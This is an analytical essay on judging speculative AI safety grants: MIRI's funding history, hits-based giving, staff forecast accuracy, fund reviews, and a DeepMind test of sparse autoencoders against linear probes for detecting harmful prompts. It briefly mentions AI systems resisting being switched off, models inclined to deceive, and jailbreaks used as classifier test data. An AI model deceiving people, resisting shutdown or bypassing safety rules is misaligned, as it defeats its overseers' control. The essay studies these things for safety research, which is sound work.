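An organisation can reasonably say that outsiders will misjudge its work if it also says what they should look at instead. Beckstead had invited MIRI to do this. Soares's published reply doesn't propose another test, though MIRI's view implied at least three others.

If reviewers were unimpressed because they lacked time, people with more time should have rated the work more highly. The evidence was mixed. Christiano had thought about these topics the longest and tended to be the most optimistic advisor, but he had also collaborated with MIRI. Dewey remained unconvinced after 100 hours, although Soares later took some of the blame for explaining the agenda badly. A funder could have tested the explanation by paying several new reviewers to spend 100 hours with MIRI and others to spend 100 hours with a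 different research group, to check whether people warm to any group they get to know.

Yudkowsky's email contained another possible test. He expected the main benefit to come from researchers learning which simple ideas fail. One example was a proposal for making an AI system indifferent to whether people switch it off. The first version didn't work, but anyone who knew about it could avoid repeating the mistake. Somebody could ask new graduate students how they would design an off switch, then count how many already know why the simplest designs fail.

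The third test was to wait for MIRI to build a track record. Soares hoped that outsiders would find it easier to judge MIRI's mathematical intuitions as it solved, or failed to solve, the problems it had chosen. This would work only if MIRI kept its results public.

### Benefits that nobody foresaw

Open Philanthropy also defended its grant by pointing to MIRI's record outside technical research. It thought MIRI had done good in ways that Open Philanthropy would have struggled to predict, and so had "a good chance of doing so again". MIRI had been writing in depth about the danger of AI systems with the wrong goals since 2001, when very few others paid attention, and had helped to start two educational organisations that Open Philanthropy later funded.

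This is a reasonable way to use a track record, but past surprises support a forecast only if somebody counts them and the organisation is still doing similar work.

MIRI was founded in 2000. If it had produced two large unexpected benefits in sixteen years, and such benefits kept arriving at random at the same rate, the chance of another would be about 22% within two years and 63% within eight. Two years without one would therefore be no reason to stop funding it. If the argument doesn't specify a rate and a period, no number of disappointing years would count against it.

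The way Open Philanthropy came across MIRI makes the rate look higher than it was. Conversations with MIRI's staff had helped persuade the funder to work on AI risk. If MIRI's early writing had persuaded nobody, Open Philanthropy might never have reviewed it, and nobody would have counted its failure to produce surprises. A fairer estimate would include other small groups that were promoting unusual ideas in 2001, most of which a funder has probably never heard of.

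Until 2013, MIRI concentrated on explaining AI risk and persuading people to take it seriously. It then turned to mathematics. Its success as an advocate was therefore only weak evidence that its theorems would have unexpected uses.

The advisors generally agreed that MIRI should receive some money in recognition of what it had already done. This argument is simpler and avoids the problems above, because rewarding past work doesn't depend on any prediction.

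### Renewal after one very good review

Open Philanthropy said in 2016 that it would probably reassess MIRI in more depth after two years. In October 2017, sooner than expected, it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years.

The main reason for the large grant was a very positive review of logical induction. The first two papers in the table had each solved part of the problem of logical uncertainty, but the simplest ways of solving the two parts were incompatible. Logical induction combined the advantages of both papers. The new reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy had also made more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement.

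A sceptical observer bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI's research would be no more favourable than the last. He lost, and the winner had the money sent to MIRI.

One very positive review is evidence that research is valuable, but its strength depends on how many people the funder asked. Suppose a researcher of this standing has a 20% chance of being very positive about valuable work and a 5% chance of being very positive about work with no value. A very positive review from one such researcher, chosen in advance, has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the funder asks ten and acts when at least one is very positive, the ratio falls to about 2.2. Open Philanthropy disclosed that the balance of its advisors' views still left it sceptical, and it claimed only that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable.

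A "nontrivial" chance could mean 1% or 20%. The same year, Dewey gave about a 10% chance that this kind of research, once mature, would significantly help people build aligned AI. A funder can compare many numerical estimates like this with what happens, which it can't do with "nontrivial".

### Research that outsiders could not read

MIRI (2017) had meanwhile announced that it was exploring new research directions alongside Agent Foundations. Soares (2018) described them in *2018 Update* as a search for new foundations for AI, designed from the start to be transparent and easier to align. These foundations were meant as an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by making many small corrections. MIRI planned to write software to test its ideas and wanted to hire engineers.

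MIRI would also stop publishing most of its results, releasing research only when somebody decided to, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. Soares feared that a deep insight into alignment might also help people build more powerful AI before anyone could control it. Researchers who worried about this had been holding back ideas, and reported that they thought more freely in closed meetings. MIRI also expected to work faster without having to explain half-formed ideas to people who had no use for them yet.

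Soares admitted that the policy would make it harder for donors to tell whether the work deserved support, and he expected MIRI to bear the full burden of that. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Jack Clark of OpenAI thought the experiment was useful, if only because others could learn from its consequences.

The policy made it harder for outsiders to judge MIRI's research by waiting for results. Two years without a paper are a bad sign for a group that normally publishes, but under MIRI's policy both a successful project and a failing one could go two years without publishing. The record of solved problems that Soares had hoped in 2016 would settle the argument was now mostly private.

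The 2016 review shows that secrecy need not have prevented checking, since Dewey and Christiano assessed logical induction before MIRI was willing to discuss it publicly. Soares also wrote that many MIRI staff had models of "what sorts of short-term feats indicate progress". They could have listed a few of those feats, with dates, and given the list to a trusted reviewer. The reviewer could later have told donors how many MIRI had achieved, without revealing the methods.

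### What happened to the conditions

Open Philanthropy's funding for MIRI kept growing after MIRI stopped publishing most of its work. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* reports a further grant in February 2019, which eventually came to $2.65 million over two years. Open Philanthropy saw the arguments for and against much as before, and a committee set the amount. Its *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes how staff and outside advisors on the committee read material from several organisations, discussed it and voted on how to divide a fixed budget. Open Philanthropy then averaged their votes.

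In 2020 Open Philanthropy used the same procedure and almost the same wording for a two-year grant of $7.7 million. MIRI (2020) called this its largest grant to date. Together with money still due from 2019, the grant came to $4.38 million a year, about 60% of MIRI's expected budget. The four grants since 2016 totaled roughly $14.6 million.

In 2016, Open Philanthropy said that renewal after two years would probably require at least one of three things. The table compares these with the reasons it later gave publicly.

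| Likely condition in 2016 | Reasons given for the later grants |
|---|---|
| A stronger and easier-to-evaluate case that Agent Foundations was relevant | One very positive review in 2017, with the advisors still sceptical on balance |
| Impressive results from MIRI's newer research on machine learning | None mentioned |
| New benefits of some other kind | None mentioned |

The 2017 review arguably met the first condition, although Open Philanthropy presented it mainly as a way to judge the technical quality of MIRI's work. Technical quality doesn't establish relevance, because excellent mathematics may describe machines that nobody builds. By 2019 the case had also become harder to evaluate, since much of the money was going to research that outsiders couldn't see.

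Open Philanthropy's public explanations for its 2019 and 2020 grants to MIRI don't describe the deeper reassessment it had planned, though committee members may have seen more in private. It had called its conditions likely rather than fixed, so it was free to drop them, but it didn't say that it had. Readers therefore can't tell whether MIRI met the conditions or Open Philanthropy stopped applying them.

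### "Largely failed"

In November 2018 Soares wrote that nobody working on the new directions expected the research "to die soon". A year later MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (December 2020), Soares announced that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither of its two most senior researchers had enough hope left to keep it as their main work. Some staff left, others tried to rescue parts of the research, and the rest began looking for different approaches.

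Few organisations say this about their main project. MIRI had kept the details secret, so it could probably have reported steady progress for several more years without outsiders being able to contradict it. The admission put later donations at risk, though the risk was smaller because MIRI had already secured two years of funding and wasn't running a fundraiser that winter.

The announcement shows that researchers can decide their speculative work has failed even if they described success only vaguely, but not that an outsider could have reached the same verdict. MIRI judged the work by how much hope its leaders had for it. One reason MIRI gave for their loss of hope was that progress was too slow, given how soon they thought AI might match human abilities. If they had expected that to take fifty years, the same results might have been good enough.

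Soares couldn't say whether the project had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard, or because the underlying theory was wrong. This is Duhem's difficulty again, and it matters to a funder because poor work would be a reason to fund another team to try the same idea, while a flawed theory would be a reason to stop funding the idea. Since MIRI hadn't published the work, other researchers couldn't help find out which explanation was right.

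The failure counts against the confidence that MIRI expressed in 2018. It does not prove that Open Philanthropy's advisors were right in 2016, because they reviewed Agent Foundations, which MIRI continued on a smaller scale, and the project that failed had barely begun when they met.

### From research to warnings

MIRI tried other ideas for two years and then changed its purpose. It put policy first, communications second and research third (MIRI, 2024). It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, because it no longer expected alignment researchers to succeed in time. It wrote that they had made little progress relative to what was needed, "including at MIRI". In a status report that December, it wrote that alignment research, at MIRI and elsewhere, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster" (MIRI, 2024).

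In 2020 MIRI did not know why one project had failed, and by 2024 it said the whole field had failed. Both statements may be true, but if alignment is as hard as MIRI thinks, good and bad research groups would both have failed, so the problem's difficulty is not evidence that MIRI's research was good.

Some people drew different conclusions from the slow progress. Replying to the 2024 strategy, one reader guessed that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for an ether that didn't exist, before Einstein made rapid progress by giving up the idea. A MIRI researcher argued in a footnote that research was still what MIRI did best.

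During MIRI's first fundraiser in six years, at the end of 2025, a potential donor asked what MIRI had produced, what it had cost, which projects had succeeded, and how MIRI could tell. An employee, giving a personal view, counted Agent Foundations as a clear success because many of its ideas had become basic to how people discuss AI agents. The employee also counted Yudkowsky and Soares's bestselling book about the danger of superintelligence as a success. MIRI's big research push had failed, producing essentially nothing, but the employee thought it had been the right bet.

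Open Philanthropy's advisors had judged Agent Foundations much less favorably than the employee did, but by a different standard. The employee was judging its influence on other researchers, which somebody could check by asking a random sample of them which ideas they use and where they learned them. The advisors had asked whether the work would make AI safer, and wide discussion of an idea doesn't show that it would.

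A sensible bet can still lose, so the employee may be right about the failed project. To check, donors would need to know what chance of success MIRI gave it at the start, what success would have been worth, and what else the money could have paid for. The employee said that MIRI wants to try unusual things without justifying each one exhaustively, and accepted that donors who want a specific, known product should give it less. That is candid, but the other donors must still rely mostly on their trust in the staff.

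The employee did make one claim that outsiders could test, which was that MIRI's staff are fairly accurate when they estimate a project's chance of working. If they gave thirty projects a 10% chance each, about three should have worked. If MIRI still has those estimates, it could publish them with their dates and results, leaving out the details of any project it considers dangerous.

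## Forecasting and reviewing speculative AI safety grants

A donor can sensibly back a project that has only a 10% chance of working if success would be valuable enough. Open Philanthropy took this view in 2016, the year of its first large review of MIRI. Holden Karnofsky, who ran it at the time, wrote in an essay it published that it was open to supporting work more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value (the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up) was high enough. He compared a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 early deaths with another $1 million grant that had a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and would otherwise achieve nothing. He considered them equally promising, because 10% of 5,000 is 500.

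Karnofsky called this approach hits-based giving. As examples, he cited the Rockefeller Foundation's crop research, which helped start the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick, who paid for crucial early work on the contraceptive pill. These examples were selected because they succeeded, like the innovations in TRACES. Karnofsky acknowledged this in a footnote but said he hadn't had a huge number of philanthropists to choose from.

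Karnofsky also listed ordinary rules that he thought would exclude the biggest hits. Open Philanthropy would not insist on strong evidence or defer to experts, and it would not expect to justify its grants fully in writing. He feared that staff who had to defend a grant in public would avoid any grant with a complicated case behind it. Staff therefore recommended grants in internal documents, and other people wrote the public explanations once decision-makers had approved the basic idea.

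Karnofsky expected outsiders to conclude that Open Philanthropy was overconfident, underinformed and too reliant on its friends, because the best grants would often give that impression. Bad grants give that impression too, so outsiders can learn little from it. MIRI's prediction that reviewers would be unimpressed has the same problem. Karnofsky accepted that the critics might sometimes be right. His safeguards included disclosing personal connections to decision-makers and looking for the best counterarguments, which could improve a decision but wouldn't show whether the grants had worked.

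Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the current version of the policy, is stricter. The organisation still funds unproven ideas, but it tries to support only grantees with clear goals and outputs that people can easily check. If it isn't sure what success would look like, it doesn't fund the project. Staff forecast the odds of success and track how the forecasts turn out. Coefficient Giving also suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and it treats this as a reason to favour safer grants.

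Coefficient Giving lists some hits, including early support for the protein design laboratory of David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and campaigns that got more than 2,700 companies to promise to stop using eggs from caged hens. It also lists disappointments, such as malaria research that has not yet saved any lives. None of the examples is an AI safety grant, so they don't show what Coefficient Giving would count as a hit in that field.

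### How big a hit has to be

If a funder expects most of its grants to fail but some to succeed, any single result fits its prediction. The strategy is only falsifiable if the funder says how often it expects to succeed. The earlier discussion of long research grants showed how many failures it takes to cast doubt on a given success rate. In hits-based giving, the success rate a funder needs also depends on how valuable the hits are.

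Suppose a hit is worth V times as much as a safe grant of the same size, and a miss is worth nothing. The risky grants then do better on average if their hit rate is above 1/V. The last column of the table gives the smallest number of grants for which the chance of all of them missing is below 5% when the hit rate is 1/V.

| Value of a hit compared with a safe grant | Hit rate needed to break even | Misses in a row needed |
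|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10% | 29 |
| 50 times | 2% | 149 |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 2,995 |

A funder can therefore protect its strategy from refutation by promising bigger hits. The Long-Term Future Fund supported small and speculative projects, mostly on AI safety in its later years. It made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, according to EA Funds, the group of charitable funds it belonged to. At that pace, making 2,995 grants would take more than thirty years.

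The promise may still be true, since preventing a catastrophe could be worth thousands of times more than an ordinary grant. But a funder that relies on such a large figure needs evidence for it that doesn't come from counting hits. It also needs to define a hit before the results arrive, or it could count a modest success as a hit when there are no real ones.

### How accurate the staff were

Open Philanthropy's internal grant proposals had an optional section for staff predictions, each with a probability and a date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022, of which 1,345 had come due. Staff had scored 743 of those as true or false.

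Prieto measured accuracy with the Brier score, as the forecasting tournament did, but used a version that gives numbers half as large. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and Open Philanthropy's staff averaged 0.217.

That average combines calibration and resolution. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events to which they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and similarly for other probabilities. Resolution measures how well their forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. A person who says 50% about everything is perfectly calibrated if half the events happen, but has no resolution. If b is the share of all the events that happened, then approximately

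Brier score = b(1 − b) − resolution + calibration error

Here b was 382 out of 743, or about 51%, so b(1 − b) is 0.25. The resolution was 0.037, which leaves a calibration error of about 0.004. The staff were therefore fairly good at judging how uncertain they were, but not very good at telling which predictions would come true. They did about as well as someone who splits the predictions into two equal groups, gives each prediction a 69% chance in one group and a 31% chance in the other, and is right about both percentages.

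That is better than guessing, and most of the forecasts had taken only seconds or minutes. Prieto's colleague Luke Muehlhauser thought that people could improve their calibration by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, but that improving their resolution would take more research into each question. Prieto wasn't sure the extra research would be worth the time.

Staff were overconfident when they felt nearly certain. Events they gave more than a 90% chance happened only slightly more than half the time, though there were just eight of them. A reader of Open Philanthropy's forum version pointed out that the smaller errors at other probabilities also tended toward overconfidence, and a further calculation then suggested some overconfidence overall.

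The study has larger weaknesses, most of which Prieto acknowledged. Staff chose what to predict, so they could pick easy questions, and the person who made a prediction usually scored it as well. Hundreds of predictions were overdue for scoring, many because staff waited to score them until the grant came up for renewal. Nobody knows whether those predictions did better or worse than the rest.

Only 13% of the predictions looked four or more years ahead. They were about as accurate as the shorter ones, possibly because staff avoided distant questions that seemed hopeless. This offers little reassurance about research that may take decades to matter. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and found it difficult to learn much from them. Many were too vague to score, such as a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather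 forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known studies had gone back to check the forecasts.

### What a correct forecast leaves out

Prieto published seven examples of the predictions. In one, a staff member gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by a certain date. Others concerned hiring, whether Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant, and whether a trusted expert would think the work "very good" after two years. The prediction closest to a final benefit was that a grantee would help win more than 20 new promises from companies on caged hens, which would improve the lives of more than 20 million birds if the companies kept them.

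Hiring on time is weak evidence that a grant did good. Suppose a grant-funded alignment research group has a 90% chance of filling its posts on schedule if its work will eventually make AI systems safer, and an 85% chance if it won't. A funder who gave the work a 30% chance of making AI safer should raise that to only 31% if the posts are filled on schedule. If they aren't, the funder should lower it to 22%, so milestones are more useful for noticing trouble than for confirming impact.

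A funder could make perfectly calibrated forecasts about a hundred milestones even if none of the grants did any good. Predictions about whether a grant will be renewed are even less informative, because the funder makes that decision. A prediction about an expert's opinion is better, provided staff name the expert in advance.

In an internal Open Philanthropy document, Muehlhauser wrote that the organization might never know whether a grant had caused a grantee's success, but could at least check whether events happened about as often as it had predicted. These checks make staff accountable for the accuracy of their beliefs, which is useful when impact is hard to observe.

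A funder could estimate its impact better by making the same predictions about applicants it narrowly rejects. If 60% of funded researchers publish a useful result within two years, and 50% of narrowly rejected ones do too, the grants probably made a difference of no more than about ten percentage points. The true difference would be smaller if the funder had picked the better researchers, and larger if other funders had supported the rejected ones. The Long-Term Future Fund had many rejected applicants to follow up, since Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that from January 2022 to April 2023 it accepted only half of the applications that passed its first screening.

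GiveWell, which mostly recommends global health grants, has an easier job than AI safety funders because it can often measure whether a programme is working, for example by checking how many people drink chlorinated water. In *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024), GiveWell staff reviewed the 198 predictions that had come due out of 660 made between 2021 and 2023. Their forecasts were somewhat too extreme. Events they had given a 10% to 20% chance (17% on average) happened 25% of the time, and likely events happened less often than they had expected.

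When GiveWell funded a programme that provides chlorine dispensers in January 2022, it gave a 60% chance that its best estimate in April 2023 would put the programme at six to eight times as cost-effective as giving people cash, or better. By that April, GiveWell didn't have enough new data to update its estimate, so nobody could score the prediction on time, even though it was precise and had a date. GiveWell concluded that it and the organisations it funds are often too optimistic about how long things take.

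GiveWell also publishes its predictions on each grant's web page, so outsiders can check what it expected and notice if it stops mentioning a prediction that went wrong. Open Philanthropy published its overall accuracy but kept most of the individual predictions in an internal database.

### Twenty-three small grants

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), the researcher Nuño Sempere reviewed two rounds of grants that the fund had made at least two years earlier. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest, and sorted the other 23 by outcome.

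| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) met or exceeded expectations. If all six grants with unknown outcomes did too, the share would be 74%. Weighted by money, the range is wider, from 41% to 76%, because the grants with unknown outcomes were larger than average. Adding the five grants that he left out widens the range for the number of grants to between 39% and 79%.

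Sempere mostly relied on short searches of Google and two online forums. At first, he took a lack of search results as a sign of failure. When he followed up on some of the grants, he found people who had produced work but hadn't published it or had made it hard to find. A few emails to the other grantees might have narrowed the range considerably, but he had chosen a quick review partly to see how much he could learn without contacting people.

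These results are hard to reconcile with hits-based giving. In Karnofsky's example, the risky grant has an expected value of 500 lives saved but a 90% chance of saving nobody, so nine out of ten such grants would do worse than expected. A fund that made only such grants would be unlikely to see half of them meet expectations. Either many of the grants were safer, or Sempere was comparing them with more modest expectations.

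Sempere's two published examples suggest the second explanation. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected because average views had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000, though he noted that nobody knew whether the videos had produced any researchers or donors. He rated a $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow as successful as expected, based partly on the organiser's own account. In both cases he assessed outputs or early outcomes, which are easier to achieve than impact.

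Sempere put the success rate at 30–40%, which he found intuitively disappointing, though he added that it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. He may be right, but without a target rate set beforehand, the review couldn't count against the fund's strategy, because a rate of 80% could have been taken as a sign of good selection and a rate of 5% as a sign of willingness to take risks.

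Sempere shared his grant-by-grant assessments with some of the fund's managers but published only those two examples. He thought that publishing the rest might upset researchers whose grants had produced nothing or harm them professionally, although most had probably taken a reasonable risk. He also worried that his own mistakes could harm people, since many of his judgements were speculative.

These are good reasons not to publish a list of failed individuals, but readers can't check the ratings behind the table. A second reviewer could have rated the same grants independently, and the two reviewers could have published how often they agreed, as the two Hindsight teams did for the torpedo.

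### The game that never appeared

By 2024 the fund was paying for many more projects, and donors knew little about what had become of them. In *Review of Past Grants*, Nicolae (2024) pointed to a $100,000 grant from July 2022 for a video game that would explain why it is hard to build an AI system that lets people switch it off. Almost two years later, Nicolae could find no sign of the game. Nicolae also claimed there were many worse cases, especially among people paid to make online content, but didn't list them.

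We can learn almost nothing about a fund that expects failures from one failed grant, particularly if a critic chose it. *Review of Past Grants* is most useful for what several of the fund's managers disclosed in their replies. The manager who had assessed the application agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect, but said this was the usual outcome for such an early project. The grant also dated from a time when money was plentiful and good projects were scarce.

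Grantees sent the fund progress reports every six months. The fund sometimes tied payments to results, but it didn't do so for the game. A manager said that the fund would probably use staged payments for a similar grant in future, but that agreeing on the criteria could double the time it takes to assess an application. The manager was also nervous about demanding money back for poor progress unless both sides had defined satisfactory progress at the start. A funder that doesn't define failure in advance may therefore find it hard to stop funding a failing project.

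Two people in the discussion also disagreed about an earlier game, in which the player controls an AI system that turns everything into paperclips. It had about 450,000 players in its first 11 days. One of them knew of nobody who had gone to work on AI safety because of it, and took this as a reason to doubt such games in general. The other had met several people who discovered safety ideas through it, and guessed that it was worth more than $100,000. They could both be right about the people they knew. One of them suggested adding a question to a survey of AI safety researchers, which would have given them better evidence.

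A third commenter asked whether hits-based funders were producing any hits, and wanted them to label their hits-based grants in advance and spend about 2% of their money on outside evaluation. For the Long-Term Future Fund, which gave away just under $35 million in total, that would have been about $700,000, or roughly $850 per grant. That wouldn't pay for a thorough study of each grant, but it would let someone interview the grantee, read their work and ask another researcher about it. It would make more sense to spend most of the evaluation money on a random sample of grants.

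A fund manager agreed that the fund should publish more reviews of past grants. The fund had commissioned some, but was unhappy with the results and was looking for a better approach. Its public reports described outcomes for a few highlighted grants. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, for example, report that a master's student who received $40,680 had published several papers and won places on four PhD programmes. Another grant of $1,500 helped test whether AI systems trained to follow instructions on easy tasks would also follow them on hard ones. They often didn't, which is useful to know. But the managers chose which grants to highlight, much as British universities chose their case studies.

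### Judging the grantmakers

Other critics object to how AI safety funders choose grants. They say few of the staff have worked at traditional foundations, applicants rarely see a scoring system, and rejections may come with little or no explanation. Some of these critics were themselves turned down for grants, which gives them a grievance as well as direct knowledge of the process.

Published criteria would help applicants and might make decisions more consistent. But they wouldn't show that a funder was choosing the right projects, and applicants might learn to write whatever scored well. Experience at a traditional foundation doesn't guarantee good evaluation either, since evaluation staff at American foundations rated their own senior managers poorly. None of the critics or defenders has compared the results of grants chosen with and without formal scoring.

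Zhang and colleagues explain that the Long-Term Future Fund leaned towards approving a grant if one manager was very excited about it and the others were neutral. They thought this would find more large successes than choosing projects that everyone mildly liked. If they were right, grants with one enthusiastic supporter should have produced more large successes, and probably more failures, than grants with broad but lukewarm support. The managers voted on disputed applications, so if they kept the votes, some of the evidence needed to test this may already exist.

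Another dispute is over whether grantmaking should be a full-time job. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* announced in August 2026 that the fund's managers were stepping back and the fund would close. It argued that full-time grantmakers spend too little time in contact with technical work to notice important ideas that others have overlooked. The fund had therefore relied mostly on part-time grantmakers who also ran organisations or did research. EA Funds took the opposite view when it launched a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, with a full-time team.

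The two funds have similar aims, so comparing their results could help settle the question. The comparison would be imperfect, because the successor will have different applicants and far more competition from other funders. It would also require knowing how the old fund's grants turned out. EA Funds called the old fund "highly impactful" and credited it with giving many organisations their first funding, but neither announcement reports what share of the 820 grants succeeded.

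The outgoing managers sensibly wanted to change the name because they thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and a new team should earn its own reputation. Giving What We Can had recommended the old fund to donors in *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, partly because it had high-quality applicants, but declined to extend that recommendation to the new team in *Effective Altruism Funds*.

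### What funders now promise to publish

The new fund has promised quarterly reports that break down its grants, give some assessment of their impact, and explain the reasoning behind a representative sample of them. Grants that need privacy will appear only in the totals. The fund has asked people to judge it by these reports rather than by its launch announcement, and expects to publish the first before the end of 2026.

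Quarterly reports will let donors see quickly whether the fund answers applicants on time and spends money as promised. The fund's explanations of its choices are less reliable evidence. In the forecasting tournament, people judged only on their reasoning wrote the most persuasive explanations but made the least accurate forecasts. The reports would be more informative if each explanation came with a dated prediction and later reports listed the predictions that failed.

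Government funders could do the same. If the UK's AI Security Institute published the expected results of each project in its alignment fund at the start and the actual results at the end, other funders could learn from its mistakes and successes.

After a recent call for proposals from organisations that help people into high-impact careers, Coefficient Giving reported that it had funded far more projects than it had expected and had underestimated the quality of the field. It also estimated that each dollar would create about $5,500 of social benefit, but warned that this figure was early and uncertain. Coefficient Giving has compared its expectations about the call with what happened, but the benefit estimate is still a prediction. It may be difficult to check, because Coefficient Giving found that applicants varied widely in how they monitored their results.

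The Transformative AI Fund expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing, with an occasional "home run" making up for the rest. It starts with about $1 million, enough for roughly 23 grants if they are about as large as its predecessor's average of $43,000. Even if each grant has a one-in-twenty chance of being a home run, there is about a 31% chance that none of the 23 will be. Giving What We Can hopes to evaluate the fund in early 2027. It will be able to examine how the fund makes decisions and whether grantees are meeting their first milestones, but it won't be able to tell whether the strategy works, because hardly any of the grants' results will be known by then.

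## Interpretability research and the search for practical tests

Interpretability researchers, who try to find out what happens inside AI models, can get evidence about their work much sooner than that because the models they study already exist. A language model is a neural network containing billions of numbers, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Nobody writes the rules it ends up following, and its engineers can't read them directly from the numbers. If researchers could read these rules, they might find out that a model was inclined to deceive people before anyone relied on it.

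### Nineteen routes to safety

People have expected other benefits too. In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, Nanda (2022) collected 19 arguments that the research would make AI safer. Researchers might check a finished model for deception, learn from today's models how later ones will behave, give regulators tools for inspecting models, or convince sceptics by finding a real example of a dangerous goal. In one entry, he asked whether the field needed a theory of impact at all, since understanding these systems would almost certainly help. Nanda, who then worked at Anthropic, wrote the list in one to three hours and described it as scattered, early thoughts. He later added that it was better to have many routes to impact in mind than to plan backwards from one fragile theory of change.

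This is sensible advice for someone choosing what to study, but a long list makes the whole agenda very hard to refute. If each of the 19 routes independently has a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 86%. If an experiment rules out one route, that chance falls only to 85%, so defenders can accept each failure and carry on almost as before.

The routes aren't independent, however, because most of them require researchers to read a model's internals accurately. Suppose there is a 30% chance that anyone can do this well enough, and each route has a one-in-three chance of working if they can and no chance otherwise. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is now at most 30%. A funder should therefore test the step that the routes share.

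In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) went through the list of theories of impact and rejected most of them. Segerie argued that interpretability researchers were pursuing too many goals, and that other methods were probably better for almost all of them. Finding a part of an image model that responds to guns wouldn't show whether the model was dangerous or merely able to recognise a gun. Segerie also expected that if a company ever caught a language model being deceptive, it would probably do so by ordinary prompting.

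One reply, *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, mentioned "many alternative routes to impact" beyond the ones it defended. These routes may well exist, but critics can't test them unless someone describes them.

Segerie went back and graded his criticism claim by claim, which few people in this field do. He was still more than 90% confident that interpretability had not been a good way to predict future systems, but was unsure whether other methods would always do better. He gave less than 10% to the claim that useful results would be too dangerous to publish. He was grading his own work, but readers can at least see which claims he gave up.

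### Splitting a model's activity into features

Researchers found it hard to understand neural networks by looking at individual neurons, the small units that do the calculations, because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores concepts as overlapping patterns across many neurons.

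A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that researchers train to separate the patterns. Let x be the list of numbers that describes the model's activity at one point in a text. The SAE has a large dictionary of patterns d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, called features, and chooses a strength f for each. It tries to rebuild x as

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training rewards the SAE for rebuilding x accurately and penalises it for using many features. A dictionary may contain more than 100,000 features, but only a few should be active at a time. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to describe what they have in common.

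Nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses against which to check an SAE's features. A feature may seem to represent legal language when the model uses it for something else. Researchers therefore tended to compare SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed the model's activity and how few features they used. An SAE could improve on both measures without researchers learning whether it had found the concepts the model used.

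### Google DeepMind's test

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a more demanding test. They reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with hard safety problems, they should already enable something that simpler tools didn't.

They chose the task of recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. The prompts included jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to bypass a model's safety rules, and harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The team trained classifiers on the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's smaller models, using 4,046 examples. They then tested the classifiers on 1,014 similar examples and on 3,850 from other datasets, including new jailbreaks.

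The simpler tool was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's activity by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the prompt as harmful if the total is high enough. The SAE classifiers worked similarly but used only one or a few features. The team expected the SAE classifiers to do better on the unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples.

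Each score in the table is the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Classifier | Similar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One SAE feature | Much worse, even on the training examples | Below the linear probe, though close in some cases |
| About 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
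| Linear probe on activity rebuilt by the SAE | About 0.002 lower than on the original activity | 0.048 lower than on the original activity |

The prediction was wrong. The SAE classifiers lost their accuracy on the prompts where the team had expected them to have an advantage. Judging by the last row, one reason may be that the SAE had thrown away some of the information needed to recognise harmful intent. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

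SAEs did help the team find a fault in its data. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a feature representing question marks was among the best at separating them from the harmful ones. The team corrected this and similar faults before running the final comparison, so the linear probe benefited from the SAE. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simpler methods could detect such faults too.

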